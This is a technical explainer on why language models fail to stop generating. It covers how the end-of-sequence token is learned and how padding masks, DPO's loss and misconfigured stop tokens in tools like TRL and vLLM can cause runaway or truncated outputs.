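# How preference training disrupts learned end-of-sequence behavior in language models

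## How a language model decides to stop, and what preference training changes

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, write an answer one small piece of text, or token, at a time, and some answers do not end where they should. A correct reply may run on into a second reply nobody asked for, a closing sentence may repeat until the software cuts it off, or the text may break off mid-sentence. These failures all depend on the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, an item in the model's vocabulary that ends the answer when the model produces it. The model learns to produce this token during supervised fine-tuning, a stage of training on example answers. Preference training, a later stage that uses judgments about which answers are better, can weaken or distort this habit.

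A model trained only to continue text can complete a prompt correctly and still not stop. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model trained this way, receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies the right name, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law, a treaty on plant varieties, and a note on the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that also went through later training stages, answers in two sentences and stops.

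### The EOS token and how a model learns it

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. At each step, the model processes the prompt and the text so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The surrounding software picks one, either at random according to the probabilities (sampling) or by always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding). It then adds the token to the text and runs the model again. Nothing in this loop checks whether the answer is complete. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes the loop as ending when the software picks the end-of-sequence (EOS) token or the text reaches its maximum length.

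A chat model's answer usually ends when the model generates an end-of-turn token. Developers store a conversation as one string in which markers separate the user's turns from the model's, and the marker that closes the model's turn also serves as its EOS token. This marker differs between model families; Lambert shows three conversation formats, each with a different closing token. If the software is set to stop at one marker but the model learned to produce another, the answer continues past its intended end even though nothing went wrong in training.

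Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example conversations with good answers, each ending in an EOS token. It raises the probability of every token in those answers by minimising a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the examples. The loss is minus the sum, over all tokens of the answer, of the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The EOS token counts the same as any other token in this sum. Baptista and colleagues show that a sum of this kind splits into a separate target for each position. A flexible enough model gets the lowest loss by matching, at each point, how often each token comes next in the data. So if 70% of the example answers that reach a certain point end there, the loss pulls the EOS probability at that point towards 0.7. In a 300-token answer, the loss pushes the EOS probability down at 300 positions and up only at the position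 after the last token.

The habit comes quickly. Lambert describes an exercise with OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on No Robots, a set of about 10,000 human-written examples. At the outset the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed turn markers; after a few hundred training steps it answers the same prompts concisely and closes with its EOS token. (This is a description of what a student should see when running the code, without counts.)

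It is much less clear why a trained model puts the EOS token where it does. Dräger (2026), in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, calls the question open and studies it at small scale in recurrent networks, an older design that carries an internal state from one token to the next. The networks' task is to copy a sequence of eight symbols two, three or four times and then emit EOS. In one type of network, the internal state held a countdown of the steps remaining. At the boundary between two copies, Dräger shifted that state to what it would be with one fewer copy left. The network then stopped one copy early and got the whole shortened output right in 94.4% of new sequences. Another type of network solved the same task by a different mechanism.

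These are toy networks with 128 internal units, and current chat models are nearly all transformers, which work differently. The length of a copying task is also fixed in advance, unlike the length of an essay. But if something similar happens in large models, the computation that leads to stopping begins long before the EOS token appears, and training that changes the text in between could disturb it without targeting the EOS token.

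Some routine data handling also affects what the model learns about endings. Training software processes examples in batches of equal length, so it fills out the shorter ones with a padding token. It truncates examples that exceed a maximum length, which removes their EOS token. An answer is also called truncated if it reaches the length limit before the model produces an EOS token. The loss mask marks which positions count in the training objective, and it normally excludes the padding and the user's words. Lambert notes that in conversations with several turns, some developers count all of the model's turns and others only the last. This choice also determines how many end-of-turn tokens the model learns from.

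### The stopping probability

Let h_t be the stopping probability at position t, that is, the probability the model gives the EOS token there, given the prompt and the text so far. Each step then amounts to a choice between stopping and continuing, followed, if the text continues, by a choice of token. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, prove that this two-stage description yields exactly the same distribution over answers as the usual single draw from the vocabulary. The chance of passing n positions without stopping is the product of the chances of continuing at each of them:

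(1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_n)

Inside a word or a clause h_t is normally close to zero, so those factors are close to 1 and hardly matter. What matters is the places where an answer could plausibly end, mostly the ends of sentences. Suppose the stopping probability is the same at every sentence end and negligible elsewhere:

| Stopping probability at each sentence end | Chance of running past 20 sentence ends | Average number of sentences |
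|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 10^20 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in a million | 2 |
| 0.1 | about 12% | 10 |
| 0.01 | about 82% | 100 |

The effect is very uneven. If the probability of stopping falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the model adds an occasional sentence, which a user may not notice, but a fall to 0.1 makes something that almost never happened occur in one answer in eight.

The product also holds for a collection of answers, provided h_t is averaged over the answers still running at position t. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) define it this way in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*. Answers that are slow to stop count for more in this average at later positions, because the others have already ended. If 95% of a model's answers have a stopping probability of 0.9 at every sentence end and 5% have 0.1, the average is 0.86 at the first sentence end, 0.64 at the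 second and 0.25 at the third, even though no single answer's stopping probability has changed. A measured fall in stopping probability with length is therefore weak evidence that long texts themselves make a model less likely to stop.

In some designs, a model's answer can go on forever. Du and colleagues construct a small recurrent network whose stopping probability never reaches zero but shrinks so fast, as 1/(e^t + 1) at step t, that about 30% of its outputs never end. They also prove that this cannot happen in a transformer with a fixed number of layers. Its internal values stay within bounds however long the text gets, so its stopping probability never falls below some positive value, and the answer eventually ends with probability 1.

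The theorem guarantees little in practice. If the stopping probability stayed at a lower bound of one in a million, more than 99% of answers would reach a limit of 4,000 tokens. The proof also assumes that tokens are sampled from the full probability distribution. Greedy decoding ends an answer only when EOS is the most probable token, so an answer never ends if EOS has a probability of 0.3 at every position and some other token always has 0.4.

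### Late, never, too early

A disturbed stopping probability can produce three quite different failures, and they call for different remedies.

In the mildest case, the model stops later but its text stays coherent. The probability of stopping drops where a shorter answer would have ended, then rises again after another example, a caveat or a summary. The longer answer isn't faulty, and some readers prefer it.

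In runaway generation, the stopping probability stays near zero however long the text gets, so the output continues until it reaches the length limit. This often happens because the text has entered a loop in which each repetition makes the next one more likely.

The opposite failure is stopping too early, when the EOS token becomes probable before the answer is finished or, in bad cases, in the middle of a sentence.

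A text that breaks off mid-sentence may have a misplaced EOS token or may be a runaway answer that hit the length limit, and the only way to distinguish them is to check the last token. Average length can also mislead. If 98% of answers average 300 tokens, as before, and the other 2% run to a limit of 4,000, the overall average rises to 374. The model then appears to have become 25% wordier, although nearly all of its answers are as short as before.

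### What preference training optimises

Preference training starts from comparisons. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs directly. It measures change against a reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood when DPO began. For each token y_t of a response, take the log-ratio

r_t = log [ p(y_t) / p_ref(y_t) ]

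where p is the probability that the model in training gives the token at that point and p_ref the probability from the reference model. The ratio r_t is positive if training has made the token more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. Since the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the log-ratio for the whole response is the sum of the r_t. The loss, as documented in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a widely used implementation, then reads for one pair:

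loss = −log σ( β × [ sum of r_t over the chosen response − sum of r_t over the rejected response ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that the developer sets. The loss falls whenever the difference in the brackets grows, regardless of which tokens cause the growth. Each response's EOS token contributes one term among hundreds.

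The loss can improve even when the model becomes much less likely to stop at the end of the chosen response. Suppose that response has 300 tokens plus an EOS token, and training cuts the probability of the EOS token from 0.9 to 0.1. This lowers the response's summed log-probability by log 9, or about 2.2. If each of the other 300 tokens becomes about one percent more probable, each adds 0.01 to the sum, for a total of 3. The sum therefore rises overall, and the loss improves if the rejected response is unchanged. If the stopping probability has also fallen from 0.9 to 0.1 at every sentence end, about one answer in eight now continues past 20 sentence ends.

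This follows from the formula alone and is not evidence that DPO makes such a trade in practice. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' totals. SFT leaves much less room for the trade. It also adds up per-token terms, but each has its own optimum in the data, so a badly placed EOS probability still adds to the loss however well the model predicts the other tokens.

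Hugging Face states, without giving figures, that DPO typically widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses more by making the rejected ones less likely than by making the chosen ones more likely. Both responses normally end with the same EOS token, so the loss rewards raising its probability in one and lowering it in the other. Because of this conflict, the developers of Llama 3 removed such tokens from the DPO loss. Standard DPO also trains on a fixed set of responses. The model generates no responses of its own during training, so a tendency to run on can grow without any runaway answer entering the loss.

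In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model learns from answers it writes itself. Developers first use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score. The language model then samples answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) distributes the score over the tokens using a value model, which estimates the expected score at each position, and raises the probability of tokens that led to better results than expected. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no value model. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average, then makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer beat the average and less likely if it fell short. Both algorithms limit how far a single update can move the model, and the RLHF objective given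 by Baptista and colleagues also penalizes drift from the reference model.

Both algorithms reinforce or discourage the EOS token along with the rest of the answer, without scoring the decision to stop separately. A truncated answer has no EOS token to reinforce or discourage, and its score depends on how the reward model handles text without an ending. This can be a problem because, as Lambert notes, reward models often compute their score at the EOS position.

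### How often models fail to stop

Cheng and colleagues supply a baseline. They took three models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, each in its base version and in the fine-tuned version that its developer released for chat. For each of four tasks they drew 100 answers to each of 100 prompts, sampling at temperature 1 (the model's own probabilities) from the 100 most probable tokens, with a limit of 4,000 new tokens. The truncation rate is the share of answers that reached this limit without an EOS token. Each cell gives the base model's rate, then the fine-tuned model's:

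| Model | Mathematics | Stories | Coding | Sentence completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73% / 0.00% | 0.05% / 0.00% | 0.08% / 0.04% | 3.13% / 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.05% / 0.12% | 3.25% / 0.00% | 0.95% / 0.00% | 1.74% / 0.00% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36% / 0.00% | 0.66% / 0.00% | 4.32% / 0.00% | 1.19% / 0.00% |

In total, about 1,750 of the base models' 120,000 answers were truncated, compared with 16 of the fine-tuned models' 120,000. Ten of the twelve fine-tuned settings had no truncated answers. After the first fine-tuning, Meta trained the Llama model with DPO and Google trained the Gemma model with reinforcement learning, so these methods can preserve a model's ability to stop. Qwen3-8B doesn't show this either way, because its developer trained it mainly to imitate larger models. At this limit and on tasks like these, a truncation rate of even 1% in a chat model is a sign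 that something went wrong.

Finding no truncated answers in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%. The 10,000 answers also come from only 100 prompts, so the sample could miss a rare kind of prompt that sets off a loop. The comparison covers finished products and has no measurement between SFT and preference training, so it doesn't show whether either stage caused the improvement. Cheng and colleagues also switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. That reasoning can take thousands of tokens, so with thinking mode on, a limit of 4,000 would cut off many answers that would otherwise have ended properly.

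In the same experiment, the fine-tuned models generally wrote longer answers than their base versions, partly because a base model often treats a prompt as a short passage to complete. But the fine-tuned models almost never ran into the limit, so wordiness is distinct from runaway generation.

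## Padding that hides the EOS token from training

The chat models that Cheng and colleagues tested almost always stopped. But people who fine-tune a model themselves often report that it learns its task and answers correctly, then keeps writing until it reaches the length limit. A common cause is the way their training code handles padding.

Many base models, such as GPT-2, have no padding token because their developers trained them on long stretches of joined text that didn't need one. Fine-tuning on batches of answers with different lengths does require one, so developers usually use the EOS token as padding. This causes harm only when the software excludes padding from the loss by searching for the padding token, because it then excludes every real EOS token too.

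### A six-token example

The answer "It is Paris." has five tokens, including EOS. Another answer in the batch has six, so the software adds one padding token to the shorter answer. The data collator, which assembles the batch, also lists the labels, the tokens the model should predict. The loss ignores any position labeled −100, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
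|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token in the batch | It | is | Paris | . | EOS | EOS (padding) |
| Label, masking by identity | It | is | Paris | . | −100 | −100 |
| Label, masking by position | It | is | Paris | . | EOS | −100 |

A collator that masks by token identity writes −100 wherever the token equals the padding token, so it treats positions 5 and 6 the same. Masking by position avoids this because the collator uses the length of the real answer and writes −100 only after the answer ends.

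With masking by identity, the loss for this answer has four terms instead of five. The missing term is −log h, where h is the model's probability of stopping after "It is Paris." The loss is therefore the same whether h is 0.9 or 0.0001.

The rest of the training data may push h down, even though the missing term doesn't. In longer answers, the loss still includes the position after every sentence before the last, and the correct prediction there is always to continue. Suppose every answer has ten sentences and the model cannot distinguish the last one from the others. Ordinary SFT would pull the stopping probability at sentence ends towards 0.1, since one in ten is followed by EOS. With the EOS token masked, the loss includes nine continuations and no stops, which pulls the probability towards zero. A real model can partly detect when an answer is complete, so how far h falls depends on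 what the model had learned before fine-tuning and how long fine-tuning lasts.

### What users and developers report

One user who fine-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct found that the model generated text indefinitely, and traced this to the line of collator code that sets every padding token's label to −100. Another user trained the same model on about 90,000 mental health examples. Its output usually ran to the length limit, and otherwise broke off in the middle of a sentence or word. Masked EOS labels would explain why the output ran to the limit, but they don't obviously explain why it sometimes broke off early.

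A third user adapted a popular course notebook to fine-tune Llama 2 to replace personal details in text with placeholders. The model again never stopped generating. The user fixed this by removing both the line that set the padding token to EOS and a duplicate start token in the data. With only one of these changes, or neither, the user got either endless text or a loss that collapsed to zero. The case fits the padding explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of padding, because the fix required both changes.

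In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an early OpenAI system that learned to summarize Reddit posts from human preferences. They advise against using EOS as the padding token because SFT would then mask EOS, and the model would often continue its summary without stopping. They add that this could worsen RLHF models' tendency to write longer outputs. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) gives the same reason for padding with a reserved token or the "unknown" token instead.

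Huang and colleagues don't compare models trained with shared and separate padding and EOS tokens, so their warning is based on their experience as developers rather than a measured difference. They write that with separate tokens, their final models always learned to end summaries with EOS. In their printed sample outputs for the 1B models, the SFT and PPO summaries end with EOS, but the DPO summary appears without it. This single example doesn't show whether the DPO model failed to stop or the table just omits the token.

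PereLluis13's *PAD token set to EOS* describes a counterexample. Hugging Face's alignment-handbook, a collection of training recipes, falls back on EOS for padding and so should mask it in the labels. Yet a model apparently trained this way, and its DPO version, still seemed to end their turns. Nobody answered PereLluis13's question about this. Perhaps the starting model already produced EOS reliably and a short fine-tuning run did not change that, or perhaps the actual training run differed from the published recipe. A shared token is therefore a reason to inspect the labels, but it doesn't prove that the model will run on.

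### EOS tokens that never reach the data

A correct mask doesn't help if the example has no EOS token. *Learning to generate EOS tokens* (vwxyzjn, 2024) reported this fault in TRL, Hugging Face's library for SFT and preference training. Two TRL developers had noticed that models trained with the library's SFT tool sometimes did not learn to stop. When a user passed in a plain text dataset, the tool could fail to append EOS to the answers. In a run with OPT-350M, a small Meta model, the only EOS tokens in the batch had an attention mask of 0, the value for padding.

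The proposed fix was a template that adds EOS to every example, which gave the first EOS token an attention mask of 1. However, the attention mask only determines which positions the model attends to, and the labels determine which tokens count toward the loss. If padding uses the EOS token and the collator masks labels by token ID, the added EOS still gets the label −100, so the loss ignores it.

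Other faults can also keep the EOS token out of training. A user of a LLaMA training script found that the tokenizer's EOS token was an empty string. The script added a proper one only if the entry was missing, so it left the empty string in place, and the trained model never stopped generating. Truncation can also remove the EOS token from long examples. The same check works in every case. One can take a single batch, discard the positions labelled −100, decode the remaining labels, and see whether each answer still has its EOS token.

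Preference training may not repair a weak stopping habit afterwards. The DPO loss depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses, so an equal rise in the log-probability of EOS after both cancels out. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the EOS tokens that the model samples, and a model with this problem samples few. Both points follow from the formulas. A training method with an extra reward for stopping could behave differently.

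### Masks built by position

A collator can mask padding using the length of each sequence, without checking for the padding token. Hugging Face's *Data collators* has an example for preference pairs. The code creates a mask of ones as long as each unpadded sequence, then extends it with zeros to the padded length of the batch. The EOS token gets a 1 because it is part of the sequence, and the padding gets zeros whichever token is used for it.

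TRL's own DPO collator works the same way in the code quoted in *Remove truncation_mode from DPO* (albertvillanova, 2026), a proposal about a different setting. For each response, the collator uses the lengths of the prompt and response token lists to build a mask with a zero for every prompt token and a one for every response token. Padding with EOS therefore does not harm the mask in this version of DPO, but it may have done harm earlier, in the SFT run that produced the starting model.

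A participant in the forum thread *Why does the falcon QLoRA tutorial code use eos_token as pad_token?* posted a compromise that trains on the first EOS token and masks the rest. It is meant for collators that see only the finished batch. This is enough for a single answer, but in a conversation with several turns that all end in EOS, it would teach the model to stop only after the first turn.

The same participant considered leaving all the padding in the loss. This should mostly teach a left-to-right model to predict EOS after an earlier EOS, which never comes up in use because generation stops at the first EOS. But the participant had read of models trained this way that predicted far too many EOS tokens.

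That excess is well documented in masked diffusion language models, which fill in a fixed number of positions in parallel and can base each prediction on later positions as well as earlier ones. In *VoidPadding*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. When it filled 512 positions as a single block, it solved 28.43% of the problems. It tended to place EOS tokens at the far end immediately, which raised the probability of EOS at earlier positions until little room remained for the answer. Forbidding EOS raised accuracy to 70.66%, counting the first answer in each output, although the model then often repeated itself. A version trained with a separate padding token scored around 78%. Liu and colleagues note that left-to-right models don't show this failure, because their predictions don't depend on the padding that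 follows.

### Finding the end of a sampled answer

In reinforcement learning, the model generates the answers, so the trainer has to find where each one ends. Using the same token for EOS and padding is common here. LeonEricsson (2025), in *Fix unset tokenizer pad_token*, made TRL's GRPO trainer use EOS for padding when a tokenizer has no padding token. A maintainer agreed because he had no better solution, though he did not consider it good practice, and LeonEricsson came to dislike doing it silently. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* still documents this default.

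In the code discussed in *Fix Attention Masking in GRPO* (andyl98, 2025), the loss mask keeps the real EOS token even if the padding token is identical to it. The trainer finds the first EOS token in each sampled answer, keeps everything up to and including it, and masks the rest. Padding can only come after the real EOS, so the first match is the right one. A truncated answer fills all the available positions, so it has no padding to mistake for an ending.

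The discussion also shows that masking by identity is an easy mistake to make. The trainer had not been masking the padding placed before shorter prompts. In andyl98's test, this shifted the next token's log-probabilities by 1.59 on average after the padded prompt and did not change them after the unpadded one. The first version of the fix masked every token equal to the padding token. A maintainer objected that this token can occur in the middle of a text, and andyl98 rebuilt the mask from the prompt's own mask and the position of the first EOS.

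Using the same token for padding and EOS is riskier for the reward model. Huang and colleagues read the score at the EOS token, which their code locates by finding the first padding token and going back one position. If the two tokens were the same, the first match would be the real EOS, and the code would read the score at the last token of the text. In an example they print, this would change the score from 0.65, at the EOS token, to 0.24, at the question mark before it. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* also depends on identifying padding correctly. According to a comment in the code, the reward model scores the latest token that isn't padding, so its padding setting must match the tokenizer's.

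If developers train the reward model with the same shift, its scores are at least consistent. But in a left-to-right reward model, the score at the position before the EOS token does not depend on that token. A finished answer and the same words cut off before EOS would therefore get the same score, so the score alone would not reward the language model for stopping. This follows from how the code picks the position. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the padding and EOS tokens separate.

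### When the model stops and the software does not

Runaway output can look the same to a user even when the model was trained correctly. Llama 3's chat models end an answer with an end-of-turn token, number 128009, but the configuration files at release named the end-of-text token, 128001, as EOS. On the release date, aliozts (2024) reported in *Llama 3 8B Instruct Inference* that the model would not stop in vLLM, a program for running language models. The model was producing 128009 as it should, but vLLM was checking for 128001. Adding 128009 to the stop tokens in the request solved the problem, and version 0.4.1 of vLLM supported the token directly. One user still reported answers that would not stop in version 0.4.2, despite settings that looked correct.

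If the software doesn't stop at the end-of-turn token, it adds the token to the text and keeps generating. The model then opens a new turn, since that is what usually comes next in a conversation. Many programs hide special tokens, so the user sees a good answer, the stray word "assistant", and a second answer.

Software differs in which EOS setting it uses to stop generation. Forgather's *EOS Tokens and generate() Stopping Criteria* explains that Hugging Face's standard generation function compares each new token with the list in generation_config.json and ignores the tokenizer's own EOS entry. In April 2024, some vLLM users found that changing the tokenizer's entry worked, while changing generation_config.json did nothing. Forgather lists three stop tokens for Llama 3 chat models and two for Qwen 3.

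A participant in *On special_tokens_map.json & tokenizer_config.son*, a discussion of the Llama 3 fault, asked a useful diagnostic question: does the end-of-turn token appear in the output, or does the text go straight to "assistant"? Printing the raw token IDs with special tokens visible answers this. If an end token appears where the answer should have ended and more text follows, the stop settings are wrong. If no end token appears there, the model did not produce one.

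A more exact test needs no sampling. It feeds the model complete answers that were not in its training data, each after its prompt and without its end token, and measures the probability of every candidate end token at the next position. A value near 0.9 for a token missing from the stop list means that the settings are at fault, while values near zero for all candidates point to training. The test covers every candidate because the model may have learned to end its answers with the wrong one. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) reports, without giving numbers, that Qwen's base and chat versions use different end markers, and that mixing them in the training data produced answers that never ended or stopped mid-function.

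Forgather notes that correcting the stop list requires no retraining, since training doesn't use it. But editing the configuration doesn't help a model that never learned to produce the EOS token, according to an answer in the forum thread *How to convert from base to instruct*. The model's training examples have to end with that token, and the loss has to include it.

The same mismatch can affect reinforcement learning. Suppose Llama 3 ends a sample with 128009 while the GRPO code described above searches for 128001. With a separate padding token, the code finds no match, so it treats the answer as truncated and counts all the padding as part of it. With 128001 as padding, the code finds the first padding token and counts only one token too many, so sharing the padding and EOS tokens does less damage here than keeping them separate.

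## Llama 3 and the removal of termination tokens from the DPO loss

Although a model may never learn to stop if EOS tokens are accidentally left out of its training, Meta deliberately excluded all of these tokens from the DPO loss for the Llama 3 chat models. During DPO training, its developers had seen models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly.

### Meta's two changes to DPO

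Meta's Llama team trained the Llama 3 chat models through six rounds of SFT followed by DPO, with β set to 0.1 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Responses in the human preference data averaged 284 tokens. Llama 3's conversation format uses header tokens to give the source and destination of each message, and termination tokens to mark the end of each turn.

The Llama 3 team masked header and termination tokens out of the DPO loss in both the chosen and the rejected response. It had observed that keeping them in the loss could lead to "tail repetition or abruptly generating termination tokens". The team hypothesized that this happens because both responses contain these tokens, so the model has to make them more likely and less likely at the same time.

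The team also added the SFT loss on the chosen response (its negative log-likelihood) to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2. They did this to preserve the format of the answers and to stop the probability of chosen responses from falling, which is a common side effect of DPO.

In its account of DPO, the team doesn't say how often either fault occurred. It also gives no ablation comparing models trained with and without the mask, or with and without the likelihood term. Since both changes went into the same recipe, a reader can't tell how much each contributed. Experienced developers observed the symptoms, but their explanation of the cause is a conjecture, which can be examined more closely using the DPO formula.

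### Where the two demands cancel

Raising and lowering the probability of the same token is contradictory only if the context is also the same. In that case, the token adds the same log-ratio to the chosen and rejected totals, so it cancels out of their difference and has no effect on the DPO loss.

So a header token that opens both responses drops out of the DPO loss whether or not the developer masks it. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes masking the beginning shared by both responses in a pair to reduce its harmful effects. This mask should also make no difference in standard DPO, because the terms for a shared beginning cancel exactly unless the software adds random noise to each pass through the network.

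The cancellation ends at the first difference between the two responses, because all later tokens, even identical ones, follow different text. According to *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026), when the two responses are nearly identical structured records, DPO can therefore spread its update over formatting tokens that don't determine whether a record is correct.

The EOS token always comes after the first difference between the two responses, because responses that were identical up to EOS would be the same response. DPO therefore always adjusts the probability of EOS in two different contexts. In principle, a model can fit both adjustments by learning to stop after good answers and continue after bad ones, but this is a strange thing to learn, since a bad answer should still stop when it is complete.

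### How hard DPO pushes on the EOS token

The model first gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Raising one token's logit slightly raises the logarithm of its probability by (1 − p) times as much, where p is the token's current probability. Write m for β times the difference between the two summed log-ratios, so that the DPO loss is −log σ(m). A training step then pushes the EOS logit at the end of each response by an amount proportional to

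after the chosen response: + β × σ(−m) × (1 − p_chosen)

after the rejected response: − β × σ(−m) × (1 − p_rejected)

Here p_chosen and p_rejected are the probabilities of stopping at the ends of the chosen and rejected responses. The factor β × σ(−m) is the same for every token in the pair, as *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows in its version of the gradient.

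Because of the last factor, the upward push on EOS after the chosen response weakens as EOS becomes more likely, while the downward push after the rejected response strengthens as EOS becomes less likely. When the stopping probability falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the factor rises from 0.01 to 0.5, which makes the downward push 50 times stronger.

Suppose both responses start with a stopping probability of 0.99, the two EOS logits move independently, and nothing else changes. If the stopping probability for the rejected response takes 900 updates to fall to 0.9, it takes only about 100 more to reach 0.5 and another 30 to reach 0.1. Over the same period, the stopping probability for the chosen response rises to 0.995. A developer who checked the model after 900 updates would find little wrong, but about 130 updates later the model would usually fail to stop after a response like the rejected one.

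This imbalance arises because DPO rewards a difference between total log-probabilities. Raising a chosen-side probability from 0.99 can add at most log(1/0.99), or about 0.01, to that difference, while lowering a rejected-side probability can increase it without limit.

The push eventually ends because the common factor, σ(−m), shrinks as the model separates the two responses. The factor starts at 0.5, since the model and the reference model are identical at first. With β at 0.1, it falls to 0.05 once the difference between the summed log-ratios reaches about 29. A fall in the probability of stopping after the rejected response from 0.99 to 0.5 contributes only 0.7 of that. The rest must come from the other tokens, which for two responses of 284 tokens means a shift of about 0.05 per token. How far the EOS probability falls therefore depends largely on how quickly the model can separate the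 responses through their other tokens.

A smaller β delays this point. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7B models with values of β from 0.1 down to 0.005. With smaller values, more tokens changed greatly in probability, and at 0.005 one model degenerated. The changes were uneven, with a small share of tokens receiving very different probabilities.

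### One conflict, two opposite symptoms

In a real network the two EOS logits don't move independently. The ends of two answers to the same prompt look much alike to the model, so an update at one end also changes the other. In the extreme case, where every update moves both logits equally, only the sum of the two pushes matters. Apart from the common factor, this is

(1 − p_chosen) − (1 − p_rejected) = p_rejected − p_chosen

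If the stopping probability is 0.99 after the chosen response and 0.90 after the rejected one, the net push on EOS is 0.09 downwards and affects both, so the model becomes less likely to stop even after good answers. If the rejected response has the more predictable ending, the net push is upwards, and EOS may become more likely in places that only resemble an ending.

This could explain why Meta saw both repetition and abrupt termination. A downward push on EOS should become more common as training proceeds, because DPO raises p_chosen relative to p_rejected. When DPO lowers the probability of EOS after a rejected response, it also raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely continuation gains most. After a finished answer, that continuation may well be a restatement of the last sentence. This explanation comes from a simplified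 model, and Meta publishes no stopping probabilities that would test it.

### What the mask leaves in place

Masking removes the two terms in which EOS is the correct next token, but the stopping probability can still change. EOS shares a probability distribution with every other token, so raising another token's probability slightly lowers that of EOS. Saini and colleagues likewise note that the model's shared parameters still receive indirect updates under their own mask.

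At each sentence end inside the chosen response, the loss favours the token that continues the text, which indirectly pushes the EOS logit down in proportion to the EOS probability there. Inside the rejected response, it pushes the EOS logit up in the same proportion. These effects should roughly cancel if the two responses have similar numbers of sentence ends, but if the chosen response has many more, the net effect favours continuing.

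Masking the termination tokens is less dangerous in DPO than the padding mistake is in SFT, because the rejected response pushes the model in the opposite direction from the chosen one.

Meta's likelihood term has no such counterweight, so it matters whether the mask also applied to that term. If it did, the term would train the model to continue but never to stop, repeating the padding mistake at one-fifth the weight. Meta says the term is meant to preserve the format, which suggests that the termination tokens were left in, but it doesn't state this explicitly.

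If the termination tokens did stay in the likelihood term, that term pushes the EOS logit up after the chosen response by 0.2 × (1 − p). This push grows as EOS becomes less likely, so it works as a restoring force. Its strength depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged over tokens, which Meta also leaves open. If it is summed, the push is four times as strong as the initial DPO push on EOS, which is 0.05 × (1 − p), and the likelihood term could perhaps have protected the EOS token without a mask. If it is averaged over a response of 284 tokens, the push is about 70 times weaker than the DPO push, and the likelihood term would have been a poor substitute for a mask.

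### TeleChat2 copies the recipe

TeleAI, a Chinese developer, made the same two changes when training its models of 35 and 115 billion parameters. In *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite Meta for the method of masking the termination tokens in both responses, which they used to make DPO more stable. They also added the likelihood term with the same coefficient of 0.2 and called it crucial for performance.

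They present Meta's hypothesis as an established fact, saying the mask is "necessary" because shared tokens create conflicting objectives. But their description of DPO doesn't include an ablation either, and they don't mention seeing the symptoms themselves. Their use of the mask shows that a second team found the recipe usable at large scale, but it adds no independent evidence for the explanation.

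Meta used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 20 times higher than the 5 × 10⁻⁷ that Wang and colleagues used. A higher learning rate makes every update larger, including those that affect the probability of EOS. Some of what Meta observed might therefore depend on its learning rate, and TeleChat2 might have stopped properly without the mask.

### Masking the most frequent tokens

Saini and colleagues tested a much broader mask. They counted tokens in the first 4,000 training pairs and removed from the DPO loss every token type that made up more than 0.2% of the total. For Llama 3, this removed about 50 types, mostly commas, words such as "the" and "and", and formatting marks. The tokens stayed in the model's input but no longer contributed directly to the loss.

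The mask raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 50.43% to 53.06%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 49.72% to 52.78%. This benchmark measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed competitor, with a correction for length. Masking 50 random token types instead gave the Llama model 50.18%. That result doesn't rule out that the gain came simply from training on fewer tokens, because random types are mostly rare. In a count with Qwen's tokenizer, about 20,900 random types covered as much text as the 52 most frequent ones.

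An EOS token easily passes the 0.2% threshold. It occurs once per response, so it makes up more than 0.2% of tokens whenever responses average fewer than 500 tokens. Saini and colleagues print full lists of frequent tokens from an analysis of the same kind of data, and the lists include end markers. The Qwen list includes the model's end-of-turn token. The Llama 3 list includes the end-of-text token (128001), ranked 45th of 50, but not the token that ends a turn in Llama 3's chat models (128009).

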